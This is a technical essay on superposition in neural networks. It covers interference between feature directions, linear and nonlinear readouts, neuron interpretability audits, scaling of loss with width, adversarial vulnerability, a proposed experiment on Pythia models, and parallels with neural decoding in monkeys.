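
In a tight frame, any two neurons' activities are uncorrelated across inputs, so the two readings are uncorrelated too. But both readings contain fᵢ, which by itself would give them a covariance of σ². The interference in the two readings must cancel this, so

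covariance of the two errors = −σ²

This holds for any unbiased weights. How the feature's direction is divided between the halves affects only the size of the errors. If the division is even, the best readout of each half has an error variance of σ²(2d/m − 1).

As a check, we can rotate the pentagon so that w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and read feature 1 from each of the two neurons separately. Each reading has an error variance of 4σ², and the contributions of the other four features sum to an error covariance of −σ². The average of the two readings has an error variance of (4 + 4 − 2)σ²/4 = 1.5σ², the same as the best readout of both neurons.

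If the feature directions are random, the other features are as likely to push the two readings in the same direction as in opposite ones, so the covariance is zero on average, though it varies from feature to feature. With 1,000 features, 400 neurons, and each half's weights pointing along its part of the feature direction, the covariance's typical size is about 0.16σ². If the noise instead consists of differential correlations plus noise that is independent across neurons, the covariance is +ε.

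The tight frame and the random directions give different results, although the best readout of the whole layer recovers almost the same information from both. With random directions, a simple average of the readings from the two halves loses some of that information. Recovering it requires weights that use the correlations between the halves.

Le and Wei derived a general formula in which the covariance is ε plus a term from the rest of the noise. This second term, which they expect to be close to zero in large populations, stays at −σ² in a tight frame however wide the layer is, so a researcher who assumed it was zero would underestimate any differential noise. If ambiguity in the input adds differential noise with variance ε, the covariance becomes ε − σ², which is zero when ε = σ² even though the ambiguity limits what any readout can recover.

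Ordinary decoder training could cause the opposite mistake. Decoders that minimise squared error shrink their readings toward the average, so when fᵢ is high, both halves' readings tend to be too low. With 2.5 features per neuron and an even split, each half's best decoder multiplies the unbiased reading by 0.2. The two errors then have a covariance of +0.6σ² across inputs with varying fᵢ, even in a tight frame. Scaling both readouts to be unbiased restores the covariance to −σ².

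The effect is also harder to detect when there are many features per neuron. In a tight frame, the correlation between the two errors is −m/(2d − m), which is −0.25 with 2.5 features per neuron and about −0.05 with 10. Distinguishing −0.05 from zero takes a few thousand inputs.

Even a clear result of −σ² would not show that the features are separable. Suppose two layers each store four features in a plane. In the first layer, features 1 and 2 point in opposite directions, and so do features 3 and 4, along a perpendicular line. In the second, the features in each pair point in the same direction. The noise covariance for feature 1 is identical in both layers because reversing a direction w leaves wwᵀ unchanged. In both layers, each feature has an R² of 0.5 and the split-half covariance is −σ².

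In the second layer, feature 2 changes the activation exactly as feature 1 does, so the activation depends only on their sum and no readout can separate them. In the first layer, positive values of the two features push the activation in opposite directions. If the features are never negative and only one is active, the sign of the activation along that line shows which one, but a linear readout cannot use this information.

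## When can a nonlinear readout remove interference?

In one of those opposed pairs, considered by itself, two independent features share a single dimension, so the activation is h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is active (1) with probability p and inactive (0) otherwise. A ReLU readout estimates feature 1 as ReLU(h) and feature 2 as ReLU(−h). It makes no error when at most one feature is active. If both are active, their contributions cancel and the readout misses them both.

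That happens with probability p², and each feature has variance p(1 − p). Shi and colleagues therefore find that the readout has

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

The table compares it with the best linear readout and with the best readout of any kind, whose output at h = 0 is the probability that both features are active.

| p | Linear R² | ReLU R² | Best possible R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
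| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.638 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.889 | 0.890 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

Sparsity reduces the ReLU readout's error relative to the variance of f₁, but not the linear readout's. When p is small, the best linear estimate of f₁ is close to h/2, which is off by 0.5 whenever exactly one feature is active. As p falls, those inputs become rarer, but the variance of f₁ falls in the same proportion, so the ratio of error to variance stays the same. The ReLU readout fails only when both features are active. If p falls from 0.1 to 0.01, its errors become 100 times rarer, while the variance falls only about ninefold.

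### Positive interference

A ReLU removes only negative interference. In the pentagon, a neighbour that is active alone raises the reading of feature 1 by 0.31, and the ReLU leaves this increase unchanged. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks reduced positive interference with a negative bias, which pushes small positive readings below zero, and lengthened the feature directions to make up for the lost signal.

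With on-or-off features, we can subtract 0.31 from each reading, apply the ReLU and divide by 0.69. The result is exact whenever at most one feature is active. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, R² is about 0.87, compared with 0.4 for the best linear readout. But if features can take any value between 0 and 1, subtracting 0.31 also erases any feature that is active alone with a value below 0.31.

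A bias and a ReLU never reverse the order of two linear readings, so if their output separates active from inactive cases on every input, a threshold on the linear reading does too. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, used this to prove that the bias and ReLU do not substantially reduce the width a layer needs if the readout has to be right for every combination of up to k active features. They do improve the estimated value on typical sparse inputs. In the opposed pair, a threshold of 0.5 on h detects feature 1 exactly as well as the ReLU readout does, even though the best linear estimate of its value has an R² of only 0.5.

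### Three features in a plane

Three features with directions 120 degrees apart, so that any two overlap by −0.5, show both how much a better readout can achieve and where every readout fails. Suppose each feature is on independently with probability p = 0.1 and is read along its own direction.

| Active features | Share of inputs | Linear readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
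| Feature 1 | 8.1% | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 0.9% | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0.1% | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The ReLU readout is exact when any one feature is active. When any two are active, each suppresses the other, and the readout returns half the correct value for both.

A better readout subtracts the lowest of the three readings from each of them and divides the results by 1.5. When features 1 and 2 are on, this gives 1, 1 and 0, which is correct. It works because the three directions add up to zero, so raising all three features by the same amount leaves the activation unchanged. The activation therefore determines the differences between the features but not their common level. If no feature is negative and at least one is zero, the lowest value must be zero, which determines the level. The readout is then exact for features of any strength, not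 just on-or-off ones.

When all three features are on, the activation is zero, just as it is when all three are off. This is a collision, in which two different sets of feature values produce the same activation. No readout, however complex, can distinguish the two cases, because it receives the same input in both.

A readout can still say which case is more likely. Given an activation of zero, the probability that all three features are on is

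p³/(p³ + (1 − p)³)

which is about 0.14% at p = 0.1, one in a million at p = 0.01 and 50% at p = 0.5. The best readout at p = 0.1 has an R² of 0.989, compared with 0.939 for the ReLU readout and 0.667 for the best linear one. In terms of Shannon information, the activation carries about 1.40 of the 1.41 bits needed to specify the three features. The linear limit in this layer is almost entirely a limit of the readout.

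### Estimating all the features together

Sparse-recovery methods estimate all the features together, so that they can subtract each one's interference from the readings of the others. A basic version works as follows:

1. Start with every feature value at zero.
2. Compute the activation that the current values would produce, and subtract it from the real one.
3. Adjust each feature's value according to how well its direction matches the remainder.
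4. Move every value slightly toward zero, and set the smallest ones to exactly zero.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the values stop changing.

A ReLU readout with a bias resembles a single pass through these steps. A standard sparse autoencoder estimates features with one linear step followed by a fixed nonlinearity. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that this method cannot in general match the best sparse recovery.

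Sparse-recovery methods can exactly recover any k active features out of d from a layer whose width is proportional to k log(d/k), provided the feature directions are suitable, as random ones usually are. Garg and colleagues proved that a linear readout needs a width that grows nearly as fast as k² to stay accurate for every such combination. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap with a million features, of which 100 are active. If the unknown constants in both formulas are 1, sparse recovery needs about 920 dimensions and a linear readout about 20,000.

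Much of this gap comes from requiring the readout to work for every combination of active features. In a layer of width 10,000, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.01. If 50 active features all interfere with a reading in the same direction, they shift it by 0.5. In a typical set, their contributions mostly cancel and the shift is about 0.07. With k active features, the worst-case shift grows in proportion to k and the typical shift in proportion to √k.

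*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* proves that, for d features with random directions and any fixed set of k active ones, a width proportional to k log d is enough for a linear readout to be accurate with high probability. With 10,000 features, 50 of them active with values of at most 1, a width of about 5,800 keeps every reading within 0.5 of the correct value with 99% probability. Random noise in the activation leaves less of that 0.5 margin for interference, because the two variances add.

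Unusual combinations of features can also cause errors in a trained linear readout. Suppose a readout learns to detect feature 1 in the three-feature layer from inputs that contain either features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3. The readout that separates these two cases by the widest margin gives a reading exactly on its decision boundary when features 1 and 3 occur together. Subtracting the lowest reading, as above, handles this new pair correctly.

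Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this kind of failure in simulations with up to 10,000 features, withholding some combinations from training. When the sparse-recovery method was given the true feature directions, it detected whether a feature's value exceeded 0.5 with about 97% accuracy on the withheld combinations, regardless of the number of features. When it learned the directions, its accuracy was about 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear readout, but it lost this advantage as the number of features grew.

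Sparse autoencoders did no better than linear readouts in these simulations, mainly because they learned the wrong directions. Replacing their one-step estimate with full sparse recovery, while keeping their learned directions, barely helped. A readout can subtract another feature's interference only if it has the right direction for that feature.

### What no readout can remove

Suppose features can be positive or negative, and two different sets of feature values, each with at most k active features, produce the same activation. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero values and produces an activation of zero. Such collisions are therefore impossible if every set of 2k or fewer feature directions is linearly independent.

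The three directions in the plane fail this test for k = 2 because they add up to zero. If negative values were possible, feature 1 with value 1 would produce the same activation as features 2 and 3 each with value −1. The readout above works only because the features are never negative.

A small change in the feature directions can remove an exact collision, but this may help the readout very little. Suppose we rotate the third direction by 1 degree. When all three features are on, the activation has a length of about 0.017 instead of zero, so a readout with unlimited precision could recognise it. But if each coordinate also has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best readout could tell this activation from zero only about 53% of the time, assuming both were equally likely.

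With unlimited precision, one dimension could hold any number of on-or-off features. For example, ten features could add 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 to the activation, and a readout could decode the total like a binary number. But an error of 1 in a total of up to 1,023 would change which features are decoded as on.

Shi and colleagues give a general bound on the number of distinguishable activations in a layer. If each coordinate lies between −R and R, and values must differ by at least δ to be distinguishable, a layer of width m has at most (1 + 2R/δ)^m distinguishable activations. For example, a coordinate stored in 16 bits has at most 65,536 values, so it can hold at most 16 on-or-off features if every combination of them can occur.

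Ambiguity in the input, as with the 40-year-old who looks 44, sets a separate limit, which applies to nonlinear readouts too.

### Correlations decide which collisions matter

Low activity alone does not make collisions harmless. If the three features in the plane were each active on 10% of inputs but always together, the activation would always be zero and would carry no information about them.

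The opposed pair shows how correlation changes the best arrangement. In this example, two on-or-off features, each active on 10% of inputs, share one dimension. The table gives the R² of the best possible readout when the features point in opposite directions and when they point in the same direction.

| | Opposite directions | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Independent features | 0.89 | 0.50 |
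| Correlation of 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.90 |

If two features have opposite directions, a readout can't distinguish both being on from both being off. If they have the same direction, it can't tell which feature is on when only one is. When the features are independent, exactly one is on in 18% of inputs and both are on in 1%, so opposite directions are better. At a correlation of 0.8, exactly one is on in 3.6% of inputs and both are on in 8.2%, so the same direction is better.

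Elhage and colleagues had already seen toy networks respond to correlation in this way. The networks gave correlated features perpendicular directions where possible and otherwise placed them close together. When there was too little room for either, they merged each correlated pair into a single direction that represented the sum of the two features.

### When interference helps

Prieto and colleagues ran experiments on Wikipedia words, using correlations from real text. They trained a network with a tied readout, a bias and a ReLU on roughly 1.6 million word lists, each covering 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs.

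Their theory starts with the case in which interference helps most. Suppose that correlations are so strong that the d features vary along only m independent directions, as many as the layer has dimensions. A linear network can then reconstruct every feature exactly, and once we subtract the averages, the interference in the reading of feature i is

(1 − |wᵢ|²) fᵢ

Feature i supplies a share |wᵢ|² of its own reading, and the other features supply the rest. For example, if two features always have the same value, a layer can represent both in one dimension with directions of length 0.71. The reading of feature 1 is then 0.5f₁ + 0.5f₂, which equals f₁. Half of this reading is interference, and removing it would make the reading too low.

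Real text only approximates this case. The remaining variation causes errors, such as a positive reading for a word that is absent, and the bias and ReLU can remove some of them. Prieto and colleagues found both mechanisms for the word "Beatles". Its reconstruction had an R² above 0.5 on ordinary text, but close to zero when it was the only word in the input. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the surrounding words made the reconstruction more accurate. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the bias and ReLU suppressed the false reading.

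Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights, makes networks rely more on helpful interference. If a network of width m gives each of d words its own direction of length about 1 and filters out the interference, the squared weights add up to about d. If it instead uses the m strongest patterns of correlation, they add up to m. For 10,000 words and a width of 800, the sum is about 10,000 in the first case and 800 in the second. A narrow layer has a similar effect because it has less room for separate directions.

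In a layer of width 200, words with related meanings formed clusters, a geometry quite different from a pentagon. The clusters were weaker at a width of 800 but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. The twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. A linear decoder reconstructed the months with an R² of 0.98, even though no two had perpendicular directions.

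In a smaller experiment with 12 artificial features that had the same circular pattern of correlations, the network placed the features on a circle when it had fewer than 6 dimensions. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it arranged them in opposed pairs and relied on the ReLU. With 12 dimensions, it gave each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others.

Features can be arranged by meaning even when a readout cannot recover them well. Words with an R² below 0.3 still formed clusters by meaning, apparently because the network represented what they shared with related words but little that set them apart. Circles can also form when the inputs are uncorrelated, as Prieto and colleagues found in networks that add numbers modulo 113 and use sines and cosines to calculate the answer.

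Noise is therefore only the part of the interference that still varies when the feature's own value is fixed. For the two features that always match, interference makes up half of the reading but adds no noise, because fixing one feature's value also fixes the other's.

A network that relies on correlations can become more accurate on common combinations of features but less accurate on rare ones. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network gave it a reading of 0.2 instead of 1. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* uses Christmas in July as an example of an unusual combination. A passage about it would contain fewer of the words, such as "December", that usually help the network detect "Christmas".

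## What has been measured in trained networks?

In a toy network, the experimenter chooses the features and can calculate every overlap between them. No one has a complete list of the features in a trained language model, so researchers have instead measured things that depend on interference. They have studied what individual neurons do, how a model's errors shrink as it gets wider, and how easily small changes to an input cause a network to make errors.

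### Do neurons have one job each?

Most language models are transformers. For each token (a word or part of a word), a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer adds to. Part of each layer is a block of neurons called an MLP. Each neuron computes an activation from the residual stream with a nonlinear function, then adds its own fixed output vector, multiplied by that activation, to the stream.

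*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) disputes the standard view that superposition makes MLP neurons too polysemantic to study one at a time. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image classifier in which a feature for cars seemed to spread over neurons for dogs. They thought later neurons would read the car feature from this combination of neurons, and the circuit became a standard example of superposition. Cammarata's 2026 paper reports that nothing in the network reads that combination.

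The essay's main estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Cammarata counts the positive and negative activations of a neuron separately as two "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. These figures depend on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

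Cammarata also trained an improved version of the image classifier at sizes that differed by a factor of up to 300. The smaller networks had neurons for broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated things. This is evidence against superposition in those neurons, because under superposition smaller networks should pack unrelated features together more.

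*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" when a text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and also when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs suggest that it represents two unrelated concepts, but its contribution is the same in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

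Other work measured how many neurons a model needs at a time. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, studied a model that uses only some of its blocks of neurons on each token. Keeping the strongest 7.8% of activations within those blocks and setting the rest to zero raised the model's loss, or average prediction error, by only 2.9%. The paper also acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

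That model may be unusually sparse. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models. The share of neurons needed per token fell with model size in all four families of ordinary dense models, for instance from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the number of neurons needed rose, and was about twenty times as high in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest.

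### What clean neurons would show about overlap

Features in the residual stream could overlap heavily even if each neuron represented only one feature. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer has 14,336 MLP neurons, but the residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions. If each neuron's output vector represented a different feature, one layer alone would write 3.5 features per dimension. If those features varied independently and nothing else were in the stream, a linear readout could recover only 29% of each feature's variance on average.

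The load could be much higher, because all 32 layers write to the same stream and together have about 459,000 neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so the layers seem to share one set of directions. But many neurons may write the same or closely related things, which would reduce the number of distinct features.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this division, with superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that superposition everywhere would produce too much interference. If so, Cammarata's claim about neurons is compatible with the geometry that Elhage and colleagues found in toy networks.

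Clean neurons would also be evidence that networks handle interference well. Each neuron is in effect a nonlinear readout of the residual stream. If it responds strongly to only one thing, interference from everything else in the stream rarely activates it strongly. We would expect the remaining interference to be among the weak activations, which the audits of neurons mostly set aside. But those activations cannot be pure interference, because the loss rose when Tigges and colleagues removed them. Removing pure interference should have lowered the loss or left it unchanged.

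The Gemma 3 result suggests that interference need not shrink as models grow. The largest model uses about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, but its residual stream is only about eight times as wide. If all these neurons wrote equally strong outputs in random directions, the cross-talk relative to one neuron's output would have about 2.4 times as much variance in the largest model as in the smallest. This is only a rough estimate, because real outputs differ in strength and later layers may erase what earlier ones wrote.

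### Does interference shrink with width?

Wider language models make better predictions, and less interference might be part of the reason. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts with the case where only feature j is active, with value 1. The reading of feature i then has a squared error of (wᵢᵀwⱼ)², which averages about 1/m if many directions are spread evenly over m dimensions. A typical overlap falls from 0.045 at a width of 500 to 0.032 at a width of 1,000, so doubling the width halves the squared error.

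They tested this in toy networks with up to 10,240 features. In many of the runs, the i-th most common feature had a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. They could make a network represent either all of the features or only the most common ones by changing a training term that controls the lengths of the feature directions.

When a network represented only the common features, its loss came mainly from the features it left out and fell roughly as 1/m^(α−1). When it represented all of them, the loss came from overlaps and fell roughly as 1/m over a wide range of frequencies. With α = 1.2, doubling the width would therefore cut the loss by 13% in the first case and 50% in the second. (If the frequencies are very unequal, with α above about 1.5, rare features with large overlaps dominate the loss and the exponent rises to about 2(α − 1).)

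To apply the idea to language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. They took its direction from the language-model head, the final matrix that turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token. In four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the average squared overlap between these directions was roughly proportional to 1/m. They then fitted the models' losses with the formula

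L = C/m^a + L₀

and found a = 0.91 ± 0.04. With this exponent, doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on width. Token frequencies in text have an α close to 1. If the models represented only the most common tokens, their loss would barely fall with width, so the fit supports strong superposition, provided that tokens are the features that matter.

The constant L₀ is the loss that would remain at unlimited width, and Liu and colleagues suggest that it reflects uncertainty in language. Apart from the slightly lower exponent, the formula has the same shape as the one Kafashan and colleagues fitted to mouse neurons, in which the error variance falls as 1/N toward a constant. On this reading, interference corresponds to the noise that averages out as neurons are added, and uncertainty in language corresponds to the information-limiting noise that remains.

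But the vocabulary doesn't grow in proportion to a model's width, so the result concerns wider layers with roughly the same features, where we would expect interference to shrink anyway. Inner layers may represent more features as they get wider, and Liu and colleagues did not measure those layers.

There are also reasons to doubt that interference causes the fall in loss. Random directions in m dimensions would also have an average squared overlap of about 1/m, which is close to the minimum possible when features greatly outnumber dimensions. The measurement shows that token directions are spread out, but it doesn't connect their overlaps to the models' errors.

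An exponent close to 1 is not specific to superposition either. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier model in which many parts of a network do the same task with independent noise. Averaging over them also gives a loss proportional to 1/m, with no overlapping features at all. (They argue that this earlier model applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need.)

Depth is another complication, because the wider Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study scaling, were also deeper. Liu and colleagues infer that the number of parameters in these models grew as m^2.52, where m is the width. Since the number of parameters is roughly proportional to m² times the depth, a model four times as wide was about twice as deep. Some of the improvement presumably came from the extra layers. Liu and colleagues expect the loss due to limited depth to fall at a similar rate, but they do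 not know how it depends on depth.

In their toy networks, they could change the amount of superposition while keeping the width and the data the same. A similar intervention in language models would be much stronger evidence than a matching exponent. Shi and colleagues likewise call for tests of whether interference predicts how the loss changes with width or feature statistics.

### Adversarial inputs as the worst case

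Interference that is small on average can still be large on an input chosen to make it large. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often too small for a person to notice, that causes a network to make a mistake.

To see how superposition could help an attacker, suppose that d features form a tight frame in m dimensions and that a readout uses wᵢ to read feature i. The attacker can change the feature values by a vector δ of length η, which changes the reading by

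Σⱼ (wᵢᵀwⱼ) δⱼ

where the sum includes feature i itself. The attacker does best by making each δⱼ proportional to that feature's overlap with wᵢ, which moves the reading by η√(d/m). With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this is 3.2η. Feature i itself changes by only 0.32η, and each of the others typically changes by about 0.01η. A random change of the same length would typically move the reading by 0.03η, about a hundred times less.

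A linear readout of feature i can't distinguish this attack from a real increase of 3.2η in fᵢ, and in this respect the attack resembles differential noise. But it works only because the attacker matches the sign of every small change to the sign of the corresponding overlap, and the signs rarely match this way in ordinary inputs. A network can therefore be very vulnerable to attack even if interference hardly limits the information in its responses to ordinary inputs.

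Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks when superposition formed. The attacks could change an input by at most a tenth of the average input norm. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended this work to 30 networks that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. They controlled superposition by varying how often features were active, from always to 10% of the time. Using the same attack as Elhage and colleagues, they found a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and the number of features represented per dimension.

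Gorton and Lewis also tested whether adversarial training, which uses both ordinary and attacked inputs, changes superposition. It reduced superposition, and in the pair of networks they compared in detail, average interference was about twice as high without it. But the amount of superposition did not fully predict vulnerability. Vulnerability dropped when features formed opposed pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others.

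Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied classifiers that compress their input linearly to a vector h = Ex and then compute a score wᵢᵀh for each class. The most efficient change for raising the score of class a relative to class b points along Eᵀ(w_a − w_b). Shi and colleagues point out that this formula holds with or without superposition, so the evidence has to come from the experiments:

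- Attacks found by following the network's gradient closely matched the predicted direction, with a cosine of 0.92 to 0.97.
- Attacks designed for one network worked on another 5% of the time when the two had different arrangements of directions, and up to 98% of the time when correlations in the inputs led them to similar arrangements.
- When the layer was as wide as the number of classes, the directions became perpendicular and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

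The last result is the most direct evidence that interference causes the vulnerability, though widening the layer also changes the network in other ways. Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on small photographs and found that, as they narrowed a layer, the patterns of successful attacks became more strongly correlated with the overlaps between class directions.

Gorton and Lewis looked for the same link in ResNet18, an image classifier, using versions that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. They could not measure superposition directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the networks' activations. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately for more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation,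 but adversarial training might also make activations vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct however much the features overlap.

They also counted how many autoencoder features were active on attacked images. In the last stage of the network, a strong, multi-step attack raised the average from 126 to 351, while a weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128. An attack that works through many small interfering features should increase the number of active features. But an autoencoder might also activate more features on any image very unlike its training images.

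Bereska and colleagues (2025) used a different measure and got a different answer about adversarial training. As Shi and colleagues describe it, Bereska's group estimated an effective number of features from how evenly activity is spread over the features of a sparse autoencoder. Four equally active features count as 4, but if one accounts for 97% of the activity and the others for 1% each, they count as about 1.2. As networks became more robust, this number tended to rise on simple tasks in networks with plenty of capacity, and to fall on complex tasks or in networks with little capacity.

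The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because neither measures the overlap between feature directions. Activity could become more evenly spread without any change in those directions. But the results make it harder to conclude that robust networks in general have less superposition.

A network can also be vulnerable to adversarial examples without any superposition. If a readout computes a single feature by summing 10,000 pixels with weights of 0.01 or −0.01, changing every pixel by 0.05 in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by 5, even though there is no other feature to interfere. Goodfellow and colleagues gave this kind of explanation for adversarial examples in 2015. The controlled experiments show that interference can make a network vulnerable, but they don't show how much of the vulnerability in ordinary networks comes from interference.

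### A direct test

These studies measured the roles of neurons, overlaps, losses and attacks. The brain recordings instead measured the information about one variable in increasingly large groups of neurons. Experimenters could do the same in a language model, where they can read every neuron, choose the inputs freely and run as many trials as they need.

A suitable choice of model is Pythia, one of the families in the scaling study. Its models have residual streams between 512 and 5,120 dimensions wide, and they learned from the same text. The feature should be something whose true value the experimenter knows and can vary independently of everything else, such as a temperature stated in a passage. The experiment could work as follows:

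1. Take 300,000 varied passages and insert into each a sentence that gives a temperature between 40 and 60 degrees, chosen at random. End every passage with the words "The temperature was".
2. Record the residual stream at the last word, in a middle layer. Here each coordinate of the stream counts as one neuron.
3. For random subsets of n neurons, use one third of the passages to find the best unbiased linear readout of the temperature. Measure its error variance, and so the information, on another third.
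4. Run the split-half test on each subset, training the two readouts on different thirds of the passages and measuring the covariance of their errors on the remaining third.
5. Repeat this in models of different widths, and with nonlinear readouts.

Choosing the temperatures at random keeps them uncorrelated with the passages' other features, so the signal direction is the feature direction. Using the same final words ensures the activations differ only because of the temperature and the rest of the passage.

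The test also assumes that the average activation moves in a straight line as the temperature rises, which the experimenter should check first. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single vector that steered a language model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. That experiment changed activations rather than reading them, but it is still a reason not to assume that a direction has the same meaning at every strength. If the path curves, using a narrower range of temperatures would help.

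The split-half test would fail if the activations had been transformed so that all coordinates were uncorrelated across inputs, as researchers often do when preparing data. The readings from the two halves would then also be uncorrelated, so their errors would have a covariance of minus the variance of the temperature, as in a tight frame, whatever the network had learned. Splitting the principal components of the activations into two groups would cause the same problem. The test has to use the original neurons or random directions.

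Three controls would show whether the method works:

- **A known limit.** Let the passage report a faulty thermometer whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and ask the readouts for the true temperature. This should raise the covariance of the errors by 4 square degrees and cap the information at no more than 0.25 per square degree.
- **Shuffled neurons.** Among passages with the same temperature, shuffle each neuron's activations separately, as Kafashan and colleagues did with trials. The information should then grow in proportion to n.
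- **Different depths.** Two of the Pythia models have the same width of 2,048 but 16 and 24 layers. Comparing them would show how much depth alone changes the result.

In the main experiment, the text states the temperature exactly, so ambiguity in the input cannot cause a cap. An error inside the network still could. To carry the temperature to the last word, earlier layers have to read it from the sentence that states it. If interference makes them read 52 degrees as 54 and they write the result into the stream, every neuron at the last word responds as it would to a real 54. Interference in one layer would then have become differential noise in the next. The experiment could separate this from interference within the layer:

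| Main source of error | Reading more of one layer | Comparing wider models |
|---|---|---|
| Interference from the same features at every width | Information rises slightly faster than n | Information rises |
| Interference from features that increase in proportion to width | Information rises slightly faster than n | Information stays about the same |
| An error copied from an earlier layer | Information levels off | Cap depends on the earlier layer's accuracy |

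The covariance of the two halves' errors should be positive in the last case, and zero or negative in the other two. If it is positive, repeating the measurement at successive layers would show where the error enters.

Interference from a very large number of features would be hard to identify. Suppose 100,000 features with equal variance form a tight frame in a layer of width 2,048. Going from half of the neurons to all of them would multiply the information by 2.02, compared with 2 for noise that is independent across neurons. The errors of the two halves would have a correlation of about −0.01, roughly three times the sampling error with 100,000 test passages. If the feature directions were random instead, the expected correlation would be zero, so the split-half test could not distinguish the interference from independent noise. The test could still rule out a large error shared by the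 whole layer.

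## Does information count if the network's own readout misses it?

The temperature experiment would measure what the best readout can recover from a layer. The network's next layer may recover less, because it has worse weights or can only compute weighted sums. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains, so they compare the information an animal uses with the information its neurons hold, and call the ratio decoding efficiency. Estimates range from a small fraction of 1% to about 80%.

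### Two explanations of the same choices

In *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues analysed experiments in which monkeys judged whether they were moving to the left or right of straight ahead. Neurons in two brain areas, MSTd and VIP, respond to the direction of movement. VIP neurons were more strongly correlated with the monkeys' choices, yet switching off VIP with a drug hardly affected accuracy, while switching off MSTd clearly reduced it.

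A neuron's correlation with the monkey's choice is evidence of how the brain weights its neurons. If the weights are the best possible, this correlation equals the monkey's threshold divided by the neuron's, where a threshold is the change in direction that allows 68% correct judgements. For example, if the monkey's threshold is 2 degrees and the neuron's is 20 degrees, the correlation should be 0.1. The correlations of MSTd neurons were close to this prediction, while those of VIP neurons were about 2.4 times as large as predicted.

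If information grew without limit and the brain used the best weights, the monkey's threshold would be tiny, and so would all these correlations. They were large enough to measure, which leaves two explanations:

- **Unlimited information, poor readout.** The brain mainly reads the noisiest shared pattern of activity in each area. It misses the many quieter patterns, which hold most of the information.
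- **Limited information, good readout.** Differential correlations cap the information, so many different weights recover most of it. VIP neurons are correlated with the choice because they share noise with MSTd, although the brain gives VIP little weight.

The table shows the thresholds that follow from the noise and weights estimated for each model.

| | Unlimited information | Limited information |
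|---|---|---|
| Both areas active | 4.1° | 2.2° |
| VIP switched off | 3.9° | 2.2° |
| MSTd switched off | 6.7° | 6.2° |
| Best weighting of the two areas' estimates | 3.4° | 2.0° |

Both models reproduce the main result, that losing VIP has little effect and losing MSTd has a large one. In the limited model, losing VIP has little effect because the brain barely used it. In the unlimited model, the brain gave VIP too much weight, and switching VIP off replaces that error with too little weight, which happens to harm performance about as much.

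Decoding efficiency is about 79% in the limited model, however many neurons there are. In the unlimited model it is about 2.5/N for N neurons, or 0.25% for 1,000, because the brain's readout stops improving at about 100 neurons while the available information keeps growing. An ideal readout of those 1,000 neurons would have a threshold of about 0.2 degrees. We can't infer how much information was available from behaviour, because behaviour reflects only the information the brain used.

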